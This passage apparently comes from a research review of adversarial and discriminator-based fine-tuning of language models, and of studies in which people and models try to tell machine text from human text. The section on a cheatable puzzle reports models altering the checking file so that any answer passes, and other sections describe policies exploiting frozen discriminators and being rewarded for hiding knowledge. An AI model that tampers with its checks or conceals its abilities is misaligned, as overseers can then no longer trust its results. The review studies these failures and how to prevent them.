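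A further test suggests that the critic was also a poor judge of poems. The trained 7B model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and its critic compared them in a knockout tournament. This raised accuracy on DeepMath from 57.8% to 68.4%. On poems, the tournament winner beat the original 25.0% of the time, no more often than a single attempt did. The 3B model's win rate on poems rose from 17.2% to 21.9%, but that increase is within the margin of error. The one published example of the critic's reasoning about poems is close to incoherent.

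Larger models came closer to parity, with the 1.5B model winning 7.8% of comparisons and the 3B model 17.2%. The shortfall may therefore be due as much to the limits of small models as to the absence of right answers. Relative to a 7B model, a published poet is also a much stronger demonstrator than the writer of an ordinary chat response. Cai and colleagues didn't report how varied the poems were, so we can't tell from the results whether the model settled on a few kinds of poem.

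### Continuing real meetings

Meetings are harder to copy than poems, because the participants know things that the transcript leaves out. In *GLARE*, Huang, Tan and colleagues (2026) gave a model the first part of a real meeting and a question that the participants were about to discuss, and had it write the next stretch of dialogue for all the speakers. Their data covered 2,207 meetings, many of them city council sessions. The discriminator learned to score the real continuation above several written by the current policy.

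Three people judged each of 50 pairs of continuations for every pairing of systems. They chose which continuation did more to advance the question and which was more like a real meeting.

| GLARE's opponent | Share of judgments for GLARE, usefulness | Share of judgments for GLARE, human-likeness |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 62% | 69% |
| The real continuation | 28% | 17% |

Adversarial training therefore improved on SFT, especially in human-likeness, the quality closest to what the discriminator rewards. SFT's dialogue was often fluent but strayed from the agenda. In one council meeting about property liens, it turned to the cost of recycling, while GLARE's dialogue stayed on the disputed items and included a suggestion to postpone them. The real council approved the one uncontested item and kept arguing about the rest.

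Comparing the model's continuation with the real one is a harsher test than asking whether the text sounds human. The judges received a summary of what had happened and were told to prefer the continuation that fitted it better. Huang and colleagues chose this method because judges without the summary disagreed too much. A second group of people continuing the same meeting would also have lost some comparisons, because they would sometimes have reached a different decision. In a check of 100 transcripts, 16 contained too little information for any reasonable forecast, so the model could only guess on some questions.

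Huang and colleagues also tried a frozen discriminator. The policy learned to exploit it until generated continuations outscored the real ones, and training collapsed. GAD and PARED had failed similarly when their discriminators stopped learning, so the problem doesn't require a language model as the demonstrator.

### A verifier and a discriminator together

Damani and colleagues left correctness to a verifier and used the discriminator only for manner. Their method, VARL, appeared in July 2026. It divides the work much as Adversarial Motion Priors does for animated characters, but multiplies the two rewards where that method adds them:

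$$R(x,y)=V(x,y)\,D(\phi(y),x).$$

The verifier's output $V$ is 1 if the response passes and 0 if it fails. The function $\phi$ selects or summarises what the discriminator receives. Failed responses get zero reward whatever score the discriminator gives them, so Damani and colleagues train it on only those policy responses that pass. The discriminator therefore can't identify the policy by its mistakes, and has to learn how the policy's correct responses differ from a person's.

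Because the discriminator's reward is multiplied by correctness, it should not be negative. $D$ meets this condition, so a correct response always receives a positive reward. If the log-odds replaced $D$, a correct response that the discriminator scored at 0.3 would receive −0.85 and a wrong one would receive 0, so the policy could increase its reward by answering incorrectly.

The first test was repairing short programs from coding competitions, with 22,000 human fixes as demonstrations. VARL raised a 7B model's accuracy from 50% to 65%, about as much as reinforcement learning with the verifier alone. But the verifier-only model usually rewrote the whole program, despite an instruction not to. The VARL model's edits were small, and the distribution of their sizes closely matched that of the human fixes.

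Damani and colleagues also trained a model with the discriminator as its only reward. The model learned to make small edits, as people do, but became no more accurate. The discriminator received the problem, the faulty program and the proposed fix, which is enough to tell whether the fix works, but it evidently learned only what human fixes look like. SFT also produced small edits and little improvement in accuracy.

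### Stories with their variety intact

No verifier can check the quality of a story, so Damani and colleagues used a judge model instead. A story passed if Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite ranked it above the human story for the same prompt. The 25,000 demonstrations were highly rated stories from Reddit. When a different judge, GPT-5.5, evaluated the finished models, VARL had raised the share of comparisons won against human stories from 2% to 22%. A model trained only on Gemini's verdicts won slightly more often.

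That slight advantage came with a large change in style. More than half of the stories from the model trained only on the judge had an ominous tone, compared with about 10% of human stories. About 30% were overwritten, a fault almost absent from the other models' stories. VARL's stories were much closer to human stories on 15 such features and had a wider range of styles. This supports the prediction that an online discriminator protects common kinds of response. However, the researchers measured variety over 200 stories, and there were 200 test prompts, so the result mainly concerns variety across prompts. It doesn't show whether several stories for one prompt would differ as much as several people's would.

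SFT produced worse stories than the untrained model did. The SFT stories resembled human ones on the surface but lost coherence and fell into loops. Damani and colleagues attribute this to compounding errors, which would be easier to notice in a long story than in a short repair. Training on the discriminator alone kept the stories close to human style and slightly improved the win rate.

In these experiments, the discriminator received a short description, written by Gemini, of each story's plot, characters, coherence, style and originality. When it received the full text instead, it relied heavily on length. The policy's stories then swung between longer and shorter, training became less stable, and the judge's reward fell. The discriminator was online throughout. Retraining can stop a policy from exploiting length without limit, as it did in GAD and PARED, but here the policy and discriminator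 kept adjusting to each other on length, which had little to do with story quality.

Scoring a summary removes that shortcut, but two stories with the same summary get the same score, so the discriminator can't detect clichéd phrasing that the summary leaves out. The score also depends on how a third model, Gemini, assesses originality and coherence. Matching people's stories on these summaries is therefore a weaker result than writing stories that readers couldn't tell from people's.

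### A test that the model can cheat

VARL's last test used a puzzle like Countdown in which the model returns both its answer and the file that checks it. The model can solve the puzzle or alter the file so that any answer passes. The demonstrations came from a language model, o4-mini, and 10% of them involved cheating. An untouched copy of the checking file measured real accuracy.

| Training after SFT | Answers that cheat |
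|---|---|
| Verifier only, with KL penalties of 0, 0.001 and 0.01 | Over 96% in every case |
| VARL | About 1% |

VARL also raised real accuracy from 20% to 60%, nearly matching the result of training with a checking file that the model couldn't alter. Cheating did appear around step 30, but then declined. Damani and colleagues suggest that once cheating became common, the discriminator learned to treat it as a sign that an answer came from the policy.

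In the experiment, adding the two rewards instead of multiplying them led to much worse results on this task, though it made little difference when repairing programs. To see how adding could do worse, suppose that the discriminator gives cheating a score of 0 and honest attempts 0.5, and that cheating always succeeds while honest attempts succeed 20% of the time. If the rewards are added, cheating earns 1 and an honest attempt earns 0.7 on average. If they are multiplied, cheating earns 0 and an honest attempt earns 0.1 on average.

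Damani and colleagues say the KL penalty failed because a cheating answer can share most of its tokens with an honest one. The penalties they tried were also very weak. If the SFT model cheated 10% of the time, a policy that always cheated would have a divergence of about $\log 10$, or 2.3, from it. At the largest weight, 0.01, the penalty would be only 0.023, while cheating raises the verifier's reward by roughly 0.7. The results on stories suggest that a penalty strong enough to prevent cheating might also have prevented learning, but this experiment didn't include one.

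The 1% figure is lower than successful imitation should produce, since an exact copy of these demonstrators would cheat 10% of the time. If only 1% of the policy's passing answers were cheats, an ideal discriminator would score cheating at 0.91 and honest solutions at 0.48, which would encourage more cheating. With honest attempts succeeding 60% of the time, cheating and honest attempts would earn equal rewards when about 14% of all answers were cheats.

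The details of training may explain the difference. Half of the discriminator's examples of the policy's answers were sampled from all those that had passed since the start, so the burst of cheating around step 30 stayed in its training data after the policy had stopped cheating. Once cheating was rare, a group of eight answers also had less than an 8% chance of containing a cheating answer for GRPO to reinforce. Both effects help keep cheating rare, but they might not hold in a longer run or with demonstrators who cheated more often. Damani and colleagues caution that VARL will not always prevent cheating.

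They describe the method as sometimes combining human-like behaviour with "superhuman performance", but none of the three tests shows that combination. The stories lost most comparisons with human ones, 35% of the program repairs still failed, and the model solved 60% of the puzzles, while 90% of the puzzle demonstrations were honest solutions. Training with a verifier can in principle produce a model that outperforms its demonstrators, but these models were too weak to match theirs.

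### When a discriminator learns correctness

A model trained with RARO's critic learned to solve problems, while one trained with VARL's discriminator alone learned only to imitate the look of a solution. Density-ratio theory doesn't predict this difference. If all the human repairs pass their tests and half of the policy's fail, an ideal discriminator gives every failed repair a score of zero, so the policy has to become more accurate to fool it. The difference must therefore come from what real discriminators learn.

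RARO and VARL used almost the same arithmetic puzzle, and in both the discriminator received a short answer without the policy's reasoning. RARO raised a 1.5B model from 2.0% to 54.4%. In VARL, training on the discriminator alone did little for a 3B model that started near 20%, despite its larger size. The discriminators may explain the difference. RARO's critic wrote out the calculation and had an expert's answer beside it, while VARL's discriminator immediately scored one answer at a time. Cai and colleagues also found that removing either the reasoning or the comparison eliminated most of RARO's advantage over SFT on DeepMath. This evidence is suggestive, not a controlled test, because the studies also differ in other respects, including the cheating demonstrations.

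The instructions may also have helped. RARO's prompt for mathematics tells the critic to decide which answer is correct, although the critic is rewarded for identifying the expert's answer. The critic therefore begins training by checking for errors. Training would change this only if another cue identified the expert's answer more reliably, and two bare numbers contain few other cues.

A whole program can contain many more cues to who wrote it, such as the size of the edit, the names of variables and the layout. A network can learn these cues much more easily than it can learn to simulate running the code. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) identifies the same problem in written-out reasoning.

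The paper warns that labelling all expert text as good and all the policy's text as bad teaches a discriminator to recognise style. It proposes labelling the policy's reasoning as good whenever it reaches the expert's answer, and adding expert reasoning with deliberate errors to the bad examples. Style then no longer separates the two groups, but this labelling requires an answer that can be compared with the expert's, so it is a weak kind of verifier.

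A discriminator therefore seems to learn correctness when it can check an answer and the answer contains few easier clues to who wrote it. When answers are hard to check and full of stylistic clues, as stories and long programs are, it mostly learns style. Researchers could test this by giving RARO's reasoning critic the program repairs without any unit tests. The ability to check would matter more than stylistic clues if the policy became more accurate, and less if the policy only made smaller edits.

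### Matching features without a discriminator

*Matching Features, Not Tokens* (Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's output with human text without training a second network to make the comparison. The model writes its own continuations and is trained to make their features match those of the reference texts. The features are embeddings, the lists of numbers a network uses to represent a text. The method, called energy-based fine-tuning, needs neither a verifier nor preference data.

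The simplest form of feature matching shows how this relates to a discriminator. Let $\phi(y)$ be the features of a response, and let $\mu_{\text{human}}$ and $\mu_{\text{model}}$ be their averages over human and model responses. Reducing the squared distance between the two averages is equivalent, up to a constant factor, to giving each response the reward

$$r(y)=\phi(y)\cdot\left(\mu_{\text{human}}-\mu_{\text{model}}\right).$$

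This works like a linear discriminator whose weights come from a subtraction. It is up to date whenever the averages are, and it has no separate training that could become unstable. As with the eight features in PARED, however, the policy can differ from people in anything the averages don't capture. Damani and colleagues raise this objection and argue that a trained discriminator can find differences nobody specified in advance. But their own discriminator for stories worked best when they also restricted its input.

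On coding and translation, Jelassi and colleagues report that their method was as accurate as reinforcement learning with a verifier and more accurate than SFT. It also had a lower cross-entropy than either on held-out reference text, meaning that it gave that text a higher probability. The improvement over SFT is notable because SFT directly minimises cross-entropy on its training data. SeqGAN's predictions of real text, by contrast, got worse as adversarial training went on. A model can evidently learn from its own outputs and become more accurate while still giving more probability to what the demonstrators write.

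## Tests in which people try to tell models from humans

A person can do a discriminator's job by reading a text or holding a conversation and guessing whether a human or a model produced it. Several groups have measured how well people do this and what they base their guesses on. Their results show what people take for human, and therefore what a policy would learn to produce if it were rewarded according to people's verdicts. They can't show where adversarial training would lead, because none of the groups trained a model against its judges.

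### A Turing test with a human rival

In 1950, Alan Turing proposed a test in which a judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine and decides which is the person. Jones and Bergen (2026) ran this test in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* with 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people recruited online. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human witness. Rounds lasted up to five minutes, long enough for about eight messages in each conversation.

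GPT-4.5 and Llama-3.1-405B were each tested with two prompts. The plain prompt instructed the model to convince the judge that it was human and gave context such as recent news. The persona prompt also instructed it to act like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, was included to check whether judges could detect an obvious machine. The table shows how often judges picked the machine as the human.

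| Machine | Undergraduates | Online participants | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama-3.1-405B, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama-3.1-405B, plain | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, plain | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, plain | 17% | 25% | 21% |

A machine would score 50% if judges couldn't tell it from its human rival. In a follow-up with 205 online participants and 15-minute rounds, GPT-5 with the persona scored 59%, Llama 56% and ELIZA 17%. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that a model also passed a version in Finnish, although only 36 people completed it.

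### Manner, mistakes and ignorance

The persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's score without making the model more knowledgeable, so how the model wrote mattered a great deal. Judges made small talk in 61% of rounds and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. When they explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned the witness's style of language (27%) or how the conversation flowed (23%). In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the models won because they made mistakes as a human would. That is plausible, but the persona also changed slang and personality, so the experiment can't show how much the mistakes contributed.

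Displays of ignorance helped judges identify the real person. Verdicts that cited a witness's lack of knowledge were among the most accurate, and one judge said a witness "didn't know something that any AI should know". Training a policy to convince these judges that it is human would therefore reward it for hiding what it knows, as in the thought experiment about a model that knows more than its demonstrators.

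Judges also relied on their ideas of how machines behave. Some took ELIZA for a person because its replies were rude or sarcastic. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how well a witness fits the judge's ideas of humans and machines, so a model can seem more human than a person does.

Exact imitation would score 50%, so a score of 73% fails by that standard. Someone given the right answers could have learned to reverse the judges' verdicts on this persona, and would then have been right 73% of the time. The judges received no feedback between rounds, so they resembled a frozen discriminator. The researchers had chosen the persona because it did best among five prompts in an earlier trial, which is a mild form of optimisation against such judges. When Wiliński and colleagues froze their discriminator, the policy's responses likewise came to score higher than real demonstrations.

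The persona also made the models less varied than the human participants. The online participants were 39 years old on average, while the models always played the same sort of young introvert. Each judge met that character only twice, played by a different model each time, so they had little chance to notice the repetition.

### The same conversations with other judges

In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) gave automatic judges 557 pairs of these conversations. The original human judges had identified the person in 55% of the pairs. Claude Opus 4.6 identified the person in 78%, and GPTZero, a commercial detector that relies on statistical patterns in text, did so in 89%.

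The persona prompt made models harder to identify for both Claude and the human judges. Claude's accuracy fell from 96% against models without a persona to 59% against models with one, and the human judges' accuracy fell from 69% to 40%. GPTZero's accuracy hardly changed, but it identified ELIZA only 59% of the time, while Claude did so every time. Hager and colleagues infer that GPTZero detects language models specifically, so it can miss other kinds of machines even when they are obvious.

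One of their checks closely resembles an adversarial discriminator. They trained DistilBERT, a small language model, on labelled conversations and tested it on others from the same experiment. It was right 78% of the time, as often as the far larger Claude, which had no such training. A classifier that used only word frequencies in the witnesses' messages did no better than chance, so the difference wasn't just slang. DistilBERT's input also included the judges' messages, and it may have learned habits peculiar to these few machines, though a discriminator in adversarial training is meant to learn one policy's habits.

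### Readers who know what to look for

Some people are far better judges than others. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid nine freelancers to classify news and magazine-style articles, half of them written by models. The four who rarely used language models, or never used them for writing, caught 57% of the machine-written articles and wrongly flagged about half of the human ones, yet felt confident. In the same batch, the five who often used language models for writing or editing caught 93% and wrongly flagged about 3%. The majority vote of these five was wrong on one of 300 articles.

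The experts mentioned vocabulary, such as overuse of "crucial" and "testament", in 53% of their explanations. They mentioned sentence structure in 36%, grammar and punctuation in 25%, originality in 24% and quotations in 22%. They found that models' grammar is too free of errors and that everyone a model quotes sounds the same. The inexperienced readers wrongly expected people to make fewer grammatical errors than models.

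Russell and colleagues then collected the experts' clues in a guidebook and told OpenAI's o1-pro to write articles that would fool a reader who used the guidebook. The five experts looked for different things, and their majority vote still caught all 30 articles. One expert, who treated contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, caught none of them. The persona in the Turing test exploited the same cue.

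Some clues appear only across many texts. The name Emily or Sarah occurred in 63% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of Claude's. Either name is unremarkable in a single article, and only one of the five experts noticed that the models used certain names repeatedly.

Jones and Bergen, by contrast, found no consistent link between accuracy and how often judges used chatbots. Using language models specifically for writing may matter more, since some of the poor judges in the article study used them for other tasks. Short chat messages also contain less evidence than an article. Knowing the subject does not seem to make up for a lack of experience with machine-written text. *LLM or Human?* (2026) cites a survey in which peer reviewers did not classify abstracts from their own field significantly better than chance.

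In *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), 1,054 people gave 2,318 ratings of news items and rated human and machine-written news almost identically. But models wrote about 98% of the items. If readers saw human and machine-written items in that proportion, only about 50 ratings were of human writing, too few to reveal a modest difference.

Language models have improved quickly as judges. In the study of experienced readers, GPT-4o caught at most 7% of the disguised articles. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested current models on about 36,000 documents. Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the texts written entirely by a model and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human texts. They also ran Claude Fable 5.2 on a smaller sample, and it judged correctly 97% of the time whether a text's ideas came from a person or a model, regardless of which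 had written the sentences.

### Models trained on a single author

A text may pass as human without passing as the work of a particular person. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) studied the harder task of imitating particular authors. Twenty-eight writers from leading American creative-writing programmes wrote passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 prize-winning authors. Three models received the same instructions, 20 sample passages by the author and an outline of the content. For each of 30 living authors, the researchers also fine-tuned a copy of GPT-4o on the author's complete works, using ordinary SFT with a summary of each passage as the prompt and the passage as the demonstration.

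The trained writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared human and machine passages without knowing which was which. The table shows how often they chose the machine passage and how often Pangram, a commercial detector, flagged the machine passages.

| Measure | Prompted models | Fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers: closer to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| Trained writers: better written | 27% | 58% |
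| General readers: closer to the author's style | 51% | 80% |
| General readers: better written | 57% | 70% |
| Flagged as machine-written by Pangram | 97% | 3% |

(The preferences for prompted models are conversions from the published odds ratios of 0.16, 0.13, 1.06 and 1.82.)

SFT alone was therefore enough to get past both the readers and the detector, at least in short passages. It removed habits, such as frequent clichés, that had made the prompted models easier to identify. However, Pangram was a fixed detector, and a classifier trained on the fine-tuned models' passages might still have recognised them.

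The models did not surpass their demonstrators, the 30 authors, in this experiment. They competed against other imitators, who worked from 20 sample passages, while the models had learned from all of each author's books. A perfect copy of Han Kang should beat anyone else who tries to write like her. Readers judging style saw the author's real passage beside the two imitations, but readers judging quality compared only the imitations. Including the author's passage in the quality comparison would have directly tested whether the models could surpass the author. The outline for the imitations also came from that passage, so the author had already decided what would happen in them.

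### Choosing a discriminator

Given these results, calling a model "indistinguishable" is a claim about a particular judge using particular cues on a limited amount of text. Extra time seems to help little unless the judge knows what to look for. Among online participants, judges identified Llama with its persona 35% of the time in five minutes and 44% in fifteen, a difference that could be chance. *Who are you?* (2026) cites a game in which players chatted with one partner for two minutes and were right 68% of the time, though against earlier models.

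A developer who wants exact imitation should train the discriminator on the true source of each text, not on people's guesses. A policy rewarded when people guess that its text is human will drift towards their idea of how humans sound. Guesses about the source can also distort judgements of quality. In *A moral Turing test*, participants agreed less with a moral argument when they believed a machine had written it, whether or not it had, so asking the same person to judge both source and quality risks confusing the two.

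The most accurate judge isn't always the most useful for training. In tests by Desai and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. A discriminator that recognised a policy so easily might give GRPO little training signal. Using such a judge would also be expensive. At the $27 per 1,000 documents that Desai and colleagues report for GPT-6.1 Sol, judging eight responses to each of GAD's 200,000 prompts once would cost about $43,000.

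The cues that experienced readers use are a more practical target for a writing assistant, since readers care about faults such as stale vocabulary and lifeless quotations. A discriminator limited to these cues may be good enough for that purpose, but anyone arguing that a system is safe because it is indistinguishable from a human needs to test it with the strongest judge available.

A general detector of machine-written text is also a poor replacement for a discriminator trained on the demonstrations, because it accepts text in any human style. A model trained to copy a group of doctors could pass the detector by writing like a teenager. People's styles differ enough that Claude Fable 5.2, given one unpublished conference review at a time, named the author of 55% of 15,000 reviews.

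The final test should use a different kind of judge from the discriminator that supplies the reward. GPTZero and Claude failed on different models, so a policy trained against either one might learn to fool it and still be detectable by the other. The final judge should also read many outputs together, including several answers to the same prompt, because a repeated character or name may be the only sign that a model wrote them.
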